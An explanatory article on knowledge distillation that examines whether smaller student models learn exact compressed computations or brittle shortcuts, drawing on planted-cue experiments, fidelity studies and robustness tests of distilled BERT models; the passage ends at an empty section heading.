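# Shorter Internal Reasoning Paths in Distilled Models and Their Robustness

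## What distillation copies and what a shorter internal path is

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it because large models are slow and expensive to run, and a much smaller student can often come close to the teacher's accuracy. The training compares the two models' outputs but does not constrain how the student arrives at them.

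A model's internal path is the sequence of intermediate results it computes between an input and its answer, whether or not it writes any of them down. A student's path can be shorter than its teacher's. The shorter path is sometimes the same calculation reorganised, which gives the right answer on every valid input, but sometimes it relies on a regularity in the training data and gives wrong answers once that regularity disappears. Ordinary accuracy figures often don't distinguish the two cases, which is a problem for anyone who runs a small model on inputs unlike its training data.

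### Soft targets and the distillation loss

The usual form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A trained classifier, called the teacher, gives some probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and Hinton and colleagues noticed that the small probabilities carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. An ordinary label records only the correct class, while the teacher's full set of probabilities, called its soft targets, also records which classes resemble one another.

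A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 5. Without the flattening, a confident teacher's small probabilities would hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues use the same high temperature for teacher and student during training, then set the student's temperature back to 1.

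The quantity that training reduces is a measure of mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the training inputs x:

L = average over x of KL( p_teacher(· | x) ‖ p_student(· | x) ), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) gives the loss in this form, with the temperature applied to both models. Hinton and colleagues wrote it as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term the student cannot change. When the correct labels are available, they add a second loss for matching them, usually with a much lower weight. They also multiply the soft-target loss by T² because its gradients shrink as 1/T². At very high temperatures, minimizing the soft-target loss amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits.

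For a language model, the "classes" are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and word fragments. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this version, in which v ranges over the vocabulary and each model outputs a distribution over the next token given the text so far.

With the teacher's distribution first, as above, the measure is the forward KL, which penalises a student for giving too little probability to answers that the teacher considers likely. The reverse KL puts the student first and penalises giving too much probability to answers that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose a teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Student A gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, almost ruling out the second answer, which the teacher considers likely. Student B gives each answer a probability of 1/3, which is far too high for the third.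 The forward KL is lower for B (0.32, against 1.24 for A), but the reverse KL is lower for A (0.58, against 0.68 for B).

Soft targets can bring a small network close to a large one's accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 without distillation and 74 when the large network's soft targets were added to its training. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data, though the soft targets for the other digits still held small probabilities for 3. The small network recognised 98.6% of the test 3s after they raised its bias for that class, a single number, by an amount tuned on the test set.

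Hinton and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of the parameters that implement it. This view allows a student to have a different architecture from its teacher, but it also means that the loss has no term for the internal path from input to output. Two students that match the teacher on every training input both have zero loss, even if they compute their outputs differently and would give different answers on other inputs.

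### Outputs, written reasoning and activations

Developers can train the student to match more than the teacher's final answers. They often have the teacher write out its steps before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, and train the student on the whole text so that it learns to produce similar steps. The written steps may not describe the calculation that either model carries out internally. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' note in *Position* (2026) that written rationales can be unfaithful to the teacher's actual computation.

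A developer with access to both models' internals can also compare their activations, the vectors that a network holds at each layer while it processes an input. *OPRD* (On-Policy Representation Distillation, 2026) does this with language models. Both networks process the same text, and the training signal comes from their hidden states, alongside or instead of their output probabilities. This constrains the student much more tightly than matching outputs alone, but two networks can still reach similar vectors by different operations. If the networks differ in depth, the developer must also choose which student layer to pair with which teacher layer.

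### Three meanings of "shorter"

In the simplest sense, a shorter internal path means a smaller model with fewer layers. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, while its student DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Both are transformers, networks in which each layer works on the results of the layers before it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in a single pass. A student can also use fewer components than its teacher for a given task. Researchers call the components that together carry out a task a circuit, and a student's circuit may be smaller than its teacher's even when both models have the same number of layers.

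"Shorter" can also mean fewer written steps. A language model runs once for each token it writes, so one that writes 20 tokens of working runs 20 more times than one that answers at once. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies training that moves a model from this slow procedure to the fast one by removing the written steps. The paper formally defines internalization as requiring the fast model to run in less time and agree with the slow procedure on all inputs. It distinguishes internalization from distillation because the slow and fast versions belong to the same class of model.

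Finally, a model may compute fewer intermediate states, the values that a step-by-step solution passes through. Asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model could retrieve Paris and then look up the country Paris is in. It could instead use a stored association between the tower and France, without representing Paris. Both routes give the right answer, but only the two-step route would also work for a landmark whose city the model had learned and whose country it had never encountered.

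These properties need not go together. A 6-layer student can compute every intermediate state of its 12-layer teacher if the teacher uses two layers for each state. A model that no longer writes out its reasoning steps may still compute the same steps layer by layer, or, as Tsilivis and colleagues point out, it may use a shallow parallel solution that skips most of them.

### One sum, three paths

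One example is adding eight digits and keeping only the last digit of the total (addition modulo 10). For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the total is 31 and the answer is 1. Working from left to right gives the running totals 4, 8, 9, 4, 3, 5 and 1, which takes seven additions, each depending on the one before. Adding the digits in pairs takes three rounds. The first gives 4, 5, 4 and 8, the second gives 9 and 2, and the third gives 1.

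The paired method still performs seven additions but finishes in three rounds, because the additions within a round do not depend on one another. It never computes the running total after three digits, or after five. A researcher who looked for those totals in a network that adds in pairs could fail to find them and wrongly conclude that the network was not really computing the sum. The paired method is an exact compression because it shortens the path and still gives the right answer for every possible list.

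Now suppose that the last six digits of every training list happen to sum to a multiple of ten. In the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 9, for example, the last six digits sum to 30 and the total is 34, so the answer is 4. A student that adds only the first two digits also gets 4. It is right on every training list and on every test list from the same source, and if the teacher is exact, the student's distillation loss can be as low as that of a student that adds every digit. Given the original list, which ends in 6 instead of 9, it answers 4 instead of 1. On lists of random digits, it would be right about one time in ten.

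This student uses a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data because of a regularity that need not hold elsewhere. Its path is the shortest of all, with only one addition. The step count doesn't reveal the shortcut, but a test list that breaks the regularity does. Such a test is out-of-distribution, meaning that its inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. A compositional test is a related check that combines operations or facts the model already has in ways it did not train on.

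### How far exact compression can go

Pairing works for much more than digit sums. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study finite automata, machines that read symbols one at a time and are always in one of a fixed, finite set of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Adding digits modulo 10 is an automaton with ten states. A network could simulate T steps with T layers, but Liu and colleagues prove that a number of layers proportional to log T is enough for any finite automaton. Their construction treats each symbol as a function from states to states, such as "add 4 modulo 10". Two neighbouring functions can be combined into one without knowing the starting state. Combining neighbours in rounds, as with the pairs of digits, takes three rounds for 8 symbols, seven for 100 and ten for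 1,000. The widest part of the layers grows with the square of the number of states, and no part has to get wider as T grows.

A large class of automata, which Liu and colleagues call solvable, allows even shallower solutions, whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. A modular counter needs only one layer, in which attention adds up all the inputs at once and the rest of the layer takes the remainder. For the remaining automata, constant depth at reasonable width is impossible unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be equal.

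Liu and colleagues call all of these solutions "shortcuts", which can mislead because they mean exact simulations whose depth grows more slowly than T. In the terms used above, these are exact compressions. The proofs show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. To test this, the researchers trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs passed 99% accuracy on new sequences from the training distribution.

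Accuracy fell when the inputs changed. One task was parity, deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training sequences averaged equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the networks did worse the further the test sequences moved from that balance. They also failed on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network counting the 1s and then converting the count to odd or even, a conversion that is unreliable for counts that were rare in training. The digit sum has the same weakness. A network that adds all eight digits and looks up the last digit of the total needs an entry for 72, which arises only from eight nines, one list in a hundred million. Liu and colleagues write that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts", meaning that an exact method can become a shortcut in the ordinary sense when the network learns only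 part of it.

Recurrent networks, which update a single running state after each symbol, kept perfect accuracy on the same tests. So did transformers that wrote out each state and had their attention biased towards recent tokens. The networks in these experiments all trained on the true states, without a teacher. The results are therefore evidence about what shallow networks learn, and they apply to distillation only to the extent that a student in training behaves like any other shallow network.

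### The case against training on answers alone

Singh and colleagues make the strongest version of the worry about students. Their position paper, from May 2026, argues that companies should use small language models mainly to extract structured data from text, and leave the reasoning to databases and conventional programs. Part of that case is an argument about what they call distillation without rationale. They describe a reasoning task as a chain X → R → Y, from input through reasoning to answer, so that the teacher's answer probabilities are a sum over possible lines of reasoning:

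p_T(y | x) = Σᵣ p_T(y | r, x) p_T(r | x)

A student trained on pairs (x, y) never receives the reasoning r. The input and answer rarely determine r, so the training data don't specify which internal path the student should learn. The pairs are already a compressed record of the teacher's work, and the student must compress them further because it has fewer parameters. Singh and colleagues conclude that the student will learn a direct mapping from X to Y which "may be representable only via brittle shortcuts". Such a student could match the teacher on typical inputs but fail on longer inputs, altered inputs, and new combinations of familiar parts, because nothing in its training rewarded it for learning the parts separately.

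Singh and colleagues argue this from theory and from other researchers' findings about small models, and they run no experiments. They say in their introduction that they formally prove standard distillation loses information, but they call the key inequality "conceptual". That inequality limits how much a student can learn about the task from the teacher's outputs.

The argument also has a gap, because losing the teacher's path does no harm if the student finds another exact one. A teacher that adds digits from left to right and a student that adds them in pairs differ in R but agree on every Y. If the training lists included some whose last six digits did not sum to a multiple of ten, the answers alone would rule out the two-digit shortcut. So the argument must also assume that the training inputs do not distinguish the right rule from the shortcut, and that training then tends to settle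 on the shortcut. Simplicity bias, training's tendency to produce the simplest rule that fits, is a reason to expect the second, but how often both hold in practice has to be measured. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without ever being shown one, which suggests that outputs can carry more information than the pessimistic reading allows, although recognising a digit involves no obvious chain of steps.

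Written steps would help in the digit example. If the teacher wrote out its running totals, the student would have to learn to add the later digits too, because the two-digit rule could not reproduce those totals. The student might still copy the first running total, the sum of the first two digits, as its final answer, since the two are equal on every training list. Singh and colleagues themselves accept answer-only distillation when the task is simple, speed or memory limits dominate, rationales are unavailable or unreliable, or outside tools do the missing work.

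### Looking inside a student

Behavioural tests show that a student fails but often don't show why. Four techniques for examining a network's internals recur in the research on distilled models.

Ablation disables a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measures how much performance falls. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the right token's score minus the score of a chosen wrong token. A difference of 2 means the model considers the right token about seven times as likely as the wrong one. A large fall after ablation shows the model was relying on the component. A small fall is harder to interpret, because other components can take over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

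Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run changes the Colosseum answer from Rome to Paris, that activation is sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. If an answer needs components A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would miss that A is needed. The corruption method and the metric can also change the findings, according to *Towards Best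 Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations, turning each one into a ranked list of tokens. It can reveal an intermediate state such as "Paris" partway through the network. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model uses may never appear near the top. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

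A linear probe is a small classifier, trained separately, that predicts some property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), models encoded properties that their task did not require, and models with smaller representations did so less. A student may therefore score lower than its teacher only because it has less spare capacity, even if it uses the same path.

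The results of all four techniques also depend on the inputs the researcher chooses. In the digit example, the sum of the first two digits in every training list equals the total of all eight, modulo 10. A probe for the total would therefore succeed on the student that ignores the last six digits. Patching can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher copies the early activations for all six later digits from one training list into another. The shortcut student's answer stays the same because it ignores those digits, and an exact student's answer stays the same because both sets of six sum to a multiple of ten. Copying the activation for only one later digit, where the two lists differ, breaks this pattern, so the exact student's answer changes and the shortcut student's does not.

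## Image and bit-string students with planted cues

The student that adds only two of eight digits is hypothetical, but researchers can give real networks a similar shortcut by planting an easy cue in the training data. Wu, Lubana and colleagues did this with images and bit strings in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024). They chose which cues appeared in the teacher's training data and which in the student's, then tested the students on data with various combinations of cues to see which ones they relied on.

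### Mechanisms defined by behaviour

Wu and colleagues describe each input as the product of a few underlying factors, called latents. In a photograph of a cow, for example, the factors might be the animal's shape and the background. A function g turns a setting z of the factors into an input g(z). The model f uses a mechanism I, which is a set of factors, on a particular example when

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that agrees with z on the factors in I

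Fixing the factors in I fixes the output, however much the other factors vary. If the model answers "cow" against every possible background, the shape alone is a mechanism for that answer. The set of all factors trivially meets the definition, so the smallest set that does is the informative one.

On this view, knowledge transfer succeeds when student and teacher give the same outputs across systematic changes to the factors. This tests only behaviour, not layers or circuits. A network that adds eight digits from left to right and one that adds them in pairs both depend on all eight digits, so they share a mechanism, while the two-digit student has a different one. The definition therefore distinguishes a shortcut from an exact method, but not a long exact path from a short one.

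### Photographs, boxes and parities

Each image in the dataset, called dominoes, joins a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 to a picture of a garment or accessory from Fashion-MNIST. Both collections have ten classes, and those in CIFAR-10 include ships and frogs. In the versions where the garment is informative, its class number always matches the photograph's, so every frog is paired with a shirt. Wu and colleagues also cover part of the photograph with a box of random pixels. In the versions where the box is informative, its position depends on the photograph's class.

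The photograph, the garment and the box can each be informative or not, which gives seven combinations with at least one informative cue. The teacher's data, the student's data and the test data can each use any of the seven, which makes 49 pairings of teacher and student data and 343 test results for each loss function. Wu and colleagues ran the full set with three random seeds.

The teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, image networks with 18 layers. The student could therefore represent its teacher's function exactly, so a lack of capacity can't explain a mismatch between them. But these experiments don't measure the effect of making the student smaller. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs, not from the true labels.

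The second dataset consists of bit strings. Control bits select one of several hard tasks, each of which is to compute the parity of a few specific bits. A separate, shorter group of bits provides the easy cue, because its parity can match the right answer. One version has two easy bits and three hard tasks, each of which uses three bits from a pool of eight. Suppose the pool is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and the selected task uses the second, fourth and seventh bits, which are 0, 1 and 1. Their parity is even. If the easy bits are 1 and 1, their parity is also even, so a student that reads only the easy bits gets the right answer.

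### Inherited shortcuts and new ones

When the teacher's and students' data both had an informative box, students trained with ordinary distillation learned to use the box rather than the photograph or the garment. Their accuracy on the box was nearly 100%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since locating a box is much easier than recognising a frog.

These results alone don't show that distillation creates shortcuts, because the teachers had the same bias. A teacher trained on images with an informative box relied on the box, and a student that copied it faithfully would too, so the student may have inherited the shortcut. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha et al., 2023) found that students can inherit properties other than accuracy from their teachers, such as being fooled by the same adversarial images. An experiment needs a teacher that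 doesn't use the cue to show that a student finds the shortcut by itself.

Some of the dominoes results meet this condition. Students learned to use the garment even when their teachers' data had no informative garment, as long as the garment and the box both revealed the class in the student's data. The teacher could label those images correctly from the box, and the student matched its answers while relying on the garment, which the teacher had never learned to use.

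The parity experiment is a cleaner test because its teachers learned from data in which only the hard task gave the answer. Wu and colleagues varied how often the easy cue matched the answer in the student's data, then tested the students on strings with random easy bits. When the cue matched every time, the students never learned the hard task. At lower frequencies they learned it, but they needed more training steps when the cue matched more often and when there were more hard tasks to choose from. The pattern appeared in both a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) and a small transformer.

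This is relevant to Singh and colleagues' argument against training on answers alone, which depends on training data that fit the shortcut as well as the right rule. In the parity experiment, the shortcut fully prevailed over the right rule only with such data. When the data included some counterexamples, the student learned the right rule after enough training, but a developer who stopped early could still end up with a student that mostly used the cue.

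In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), Chormai, Müller and Montavon found the same kind of shortcut, one that did not come from the teacher, in students smaller than their teachers. The teachers could already classify ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the students only had to tell five wading birds apart. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of every training picture, always the same digit for the same bird, and used random digits in the test. The teachers stayed between 97% and 100% accurate. Students that matched only the teachers' outputs averaged 45.6%, 32.0% and 24.0% for three teacher-student pairs, where guessing would give 20%. The same kinds of student scored between 90% and 92% when no pictures had digits, and 83.9%, 62.7% and 72.7% when half of them did.

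To check which parts of each picture the students were using, Chormai and colleagues divided it into 16 squares, replaced one square at a time and measured how much the output changed. For the corner with the digit, they swapped in a different digit. In the first of the three pairs of networks, the student that had matched only outputs depended mainly on that corner. Its teacher depended on the bird, so the student cannot have inherited this shortcut.

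A preference for simple rules isn't always harmful. In the fine-tuning experiments of *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on out-of-distribution images. Wu and Chormai designed their experiments to make the simplest rule wrong. Their results show what happens when a dataset contains a misleading simple cue, but they don't measure how often real datasets contain one.

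### Matching more than the outputs

If the outputs on the training data leave the student's mechanism undetermined, a natural remedy is to copy more from the teacher. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. The first, Jacobian matching, compares how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, such as a pixel's brightness. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary distillation loss:

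‖J_student(x) − J_teacher(x)‖²

If the teacher ignores the box, small changes to the box's pixels hardly alter its outputs. A student whose outputs respond to those pixels then has a higher loss, even if it gives the right answer. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) had used the method to distil a 9-layer image network into a 4-layer one. The method helped when the student had few training images, but with many images the student often did better without it.

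In the dominoes experiments the effects were small. Students tended to learn less from cues that only their own data contained, and did better on some cues that only the teacher's data contained. Wu and colleagues conclude that Jacobian matching brings the student closer to the teacher overall. But the KL divergence between the two models fell when their datasets were identical and rose when they differed, so the conclusion is shaky for developers who use someone else's teacher without its training data. The benefit was clearer on the bit strings, where the perceptron students needed fewer steps to learn the hard task, but only if the easy cue did not give the answer in some of the strings.

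Contrastive distillation compares the features that each network computes in its second-to-last layer. A function called the critic takes one feature vector from the teacher and one from the student, and estimates the probability that both came from the same image:

h(z_t, z_s) = exp(r_t · r_s / τ) / ( exp(r_t · r_s / τ) + N / |D| )

Here r_t and r_s are the teacher's and student's feature vectors after a learned linear map, scaled to length 1. The constant τ is a temperature, |D| is the number of distillation examples, and N is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched one. Training adjusts the student and the critic together to maximise

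E_matched[ log h ] + N · E_mismatched[ log(1 − h) ]

The first average is over pairs of vectors from the same image, and the second is over pairs drawn independently. The sum is high when the student's features make it easy to recognise which teacher features belong to the same image. It is a lower bound on the mutual information between the student's and teacher's features, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

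The contrastive loss strongly reduced students' use of the box when only one of the two datasets had an informative box. Of the three losses, it also gave the lowest KL divergence between teacher and student, but it lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stopped all training after a fixed number of passes through the data, and students learned every cue more slowly with the contrastive loss, so they may have used the box less partly because they had not yet learned it. Wu and colleagues expect that longer training could remove the accuracy gap but leave this to later work. They also warn against generalising from these effects, which varied with the dataset and the type of data.

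Chormai and colleagues compared output matching with four methods that also match the student's layers to the teacher's. SubDistill, one of the four, finds the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for the chosen task (here, telling the five birds apart) and trains the student to reproduce only those. The table gives test accuracy when every picture had a digit.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only | Three other layer-matching methods | SubDistill |
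|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 45.6% | 52.0–61.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 32.0% | 28.4–30.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 24.0% | 24.3–28.5% | 58.3% |

Matching layers therefore did not guarantee robustness. For the second pair, the other three methods did slightly worse than matching outputs alone. SubDistill did far better, but its students still scored 7 to 38 percentage points lower than they did on pictures without digits. Chormai and colleagues also helped all the methods by choosing training settings and stopping points using validation pictures with random digits, which developers may not have. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) takes a more targeted approach, matching the particular internal components that carry out a task.

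### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

Before the planted-cue experiments, researchers had already questioned how closely students copy their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished between a student's generalisation, which is its accuracy on new data from the training distribution, and its fidelity, which is how well it matches the teacher's predictions. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of test inputs on which the student and teacher give the same top answer.

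On handwritten digits, a small student network agreed with a teacher of the same design over 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Stanton and colleagues distilled a 56-layer network into another of the same design, and agreement stayed below 80% even after they added synthetic images to the training data. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added data, its agreement with the teacher rose and its accuracy fell. The student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher only if it doesn't copy it exactly. When the teacher was an ensemble of several networks, which was much more accurate than a single student, students that agreed with it more were generally more accurate, though not in every comparison.

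Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for the low agreement. The training inputs might not determine the teacher's function, as in the parity data with a perfect cue, or training might fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on those inputs. They found the second problem was more serious. A 20-layer student agreed with its identical teacher on about 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

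The student's starting weights greatly affected how closely it matched the teacher. Stanton and colleagues started students from a mix of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mix, training settled on a different solution, but at three eighths the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes starting students from the teacher's weights, so that methods for reducing a model's bias survive distillation better. A much smaller student can copy only some of those weights.

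Stanton and colleagues also found that a student's activations can closely resemble its teacher's while their answers often differ. They measured the resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. The 20-layer students and their teachers scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at three stages of the network, yet their answers differed on 23% of the test images. Starting a student from the weights its teacher had before training raised the CKA scores slightly but did not change how often the two agreed.

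These results don't show that the students used shortcuts. Stanton and colleagues tested them on images from the training distribution, and a student that is more accurate than its teacher may have learned a better rule. Low fidelity means only that the teacher's reliability, including its results on any tests developers ran, is weak evidence that the student is reliable.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar gap in language models. They distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved the smallest student's mathematics performance by 10.4% but a 7-billion-parameter student's by 0.2%. On the mathematics tasks, students that agreed more with their teachers were not reliably more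 accurate, and accurate students didn't necessarily reproduce their teachers' written steps, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences. A low BLEU score is weak evidence of a different method, because two texts can describe the same calculation in different words. Ramesh and colleagues planted no cues, so their study is closer to Stanton's than to Wu's and doesn't show whether the students' methods would fail on altered inputs.

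## Distilled language models on data unlike their training data

Many language datasets already contain misleading cues, so researchers don't always have to plant them. People who write example sentences fall into habits, and a model can learn the habits instead of the task. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used such datasets to test compressed versions of BERT, then a standard starting point for text classification. The compressed models nearly matched BERT on ordinary tests but fell further behind it on tests where the cues no longer worked. Two papers from 2026 seem to conflict with this finding. They report that learning from a teacher improves a language model's predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text and makes it memorise less of its training data.

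### Three tasks with built-in cues

BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. Its students, DistilBERT and MiniLM, each have 6 layers and 66 million parameters. Both learned from BERT during general language training, before any training on specific tasks. Du and colleagues then trained every model on the correct labels for three tasks, so the students did not copy BERT's answers on those tasks. The study used the same settings for every model and averaged three runs.

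In the first task, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence implies the second, they often share most of their words, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial examples, includes pairs for which this method gives the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not imply it.

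In FEVER, a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information to tell. A model can often guess the answer from the wording of the claim alone, so the two "symmetric" test sets pair each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence. In QQP, a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The altered tests for QQP, the PAWS sets, contain pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as a question about flights from Oslo to Rome and one about flights from Rome to Oslo.

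The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column is for a six-layer model, the same size as the students, that was pretrained without a teacher.

| Test | BERT-base | DistilBERT | MiniLM | Six layers, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 86.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| FEVER symmetric, version 1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
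| FEVER symmetric, version 2 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| QQP, ordinary | 90.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| PAWS-wiki | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| PAWS-qqp | 34.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 33.9 |

DistilBERT was 1.9 percentage points behind BERT on the ordinary MNLI test and 8.6 points behind on HANS. HANS has two equally common answers, so DistilBERT's 51.2% is barely better than guessing. BERT was not robust either, scoring only 59.8% on HANS and 34.7% on PAWS-qqp, where random guessing would score about 50%. BERT had evidently also learned to rely on shared words, so the models distilled from it had little robustness to lose on the PAWS sets.

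To compare models that also differ in ordinary accuracy, Du and colleagues calculate how much of its accuracy each model loses on the altered test, then divide by BERT's loss:

Δ = (ordinary accuracy − altered accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

relative bias = Δ_compressed / Δ_BERT

BERT loses 29% of its accuracy when tested on HANS instead of MNLI, and DistilBERT loses 38%. The ratio of DistilBERT's loss to BERT's, called the relative bias, is about 1.3. Averaged over the three tasks, the relative bias is 1.16 for both distilled models.

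They also tested pruning, which removes weights from BERT itself and keeps all 12 layers. With 40% of the encoder's weights removed, BERT had about as many parameters as the students. It still scored 84.0% on the ordinary MNLI test, but its HANS accuracy fell to 54.7%. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads (the units that move information between words) had a similar effect. So robustness fell even in models with as many layers as BERT. The pruned model beat both students on HANS at nearly the same parameter count. Its greater depth might explain this, but so might the fact that it kept much of what BERT had learned in its weights.

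### Reliance on easy examples

A low HANS score shows that a model fails without the cue, but not how much it used the cue on ordinary data. To measure this, Du and colleagues used a split of MNLI's development set that Suchin Gururangan and colleagues published in 2018. The split is based on the results of a classifier that was given only the second sentence of each pair. One sentence can't reveal its relation to another, so the classifier's correct answers must come from cues in the wording or lucky guesses. The 5,488 examples it got right count as easy and the 4,302 it got wrong as hard.

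Du and colleagues measured accuracy on the easy and hard examples as they pruned more of BERT. The gap between the two was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85% removed. They conclude that compressed models overfit the easy examples, as simplicity bias would predict. But the gap could also widen because heavy pruning makes a model worse at anything difficult. Beyond 70% pruning, training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply even on the ordinary test.

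There is less evidence about distilled models. MiniLM scored 17.7 points lower on the hard examples (73.2%) than on the easy ones (90.9%), but Du and colleagues compare these scores only with those of a repaired version of MiniLM, not with BERT's. The evidence that students rely on cues more than their teacher does comes mainly from the HANS and FEVER results.

The repair, which they call Robust Model Compression, makes the teacher less confident on examples that a model could answer from a cue. It begins by pruning BERT to five different levels and recording each pruned model's loss on every training example. If the loss hardly changes with pruning, the example is probably easy. If vᵢ is the variance of the five losses on example i, its difficulty is

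dᵢ = α + (1 − α)(vᵢ − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

which runs from α for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest. On MNLI, sorting examples by variance agreed with the 2018 division 82.8% of the time, although the method never uses that division to find easy examples.

The full-size BERT, trained on the task, then acts as the teacher. The method raises each of its probabilities pᵢⱼ to the power dᵢ and rescales them to sum to 1:

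sᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ^dᵢ / Σₖ pᵢₖ^dᵢ

This is the same as giving each example its own temperature of 1/dᵢ. For MNLI, Du and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the easiest example gets a temperature of 2 and the hardest a temperature of 1. If the teacher gives the three answers for the easiest example probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, softening changes them to about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. Training then does less to make the student very confident in whatever cue that example contains. The student's loss weights these softened targets at 0.9 and the correct labels at 0.1.

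MiniLM's accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 57.8%, close to BERT's 59.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary data also rose slightly. Its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 58.0% on the first symmetric FEVER set, but only from 46.8% to 47.0% on PAWS-wiki. The gap between its accuracy on easy and hard MNLI examples narrowed to 15.7 points. Du and colleagues chose α using only ordinary development data, whereas Chormai and colleagues used altered pictures to help choose their training settings. A developer could therefore apply Du and colleagues' method without knowing in advance how inputs will change, but it takes extra training time and brings the student closer to a teacher that is weak on these tests.

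### Gains from learning with a teacher

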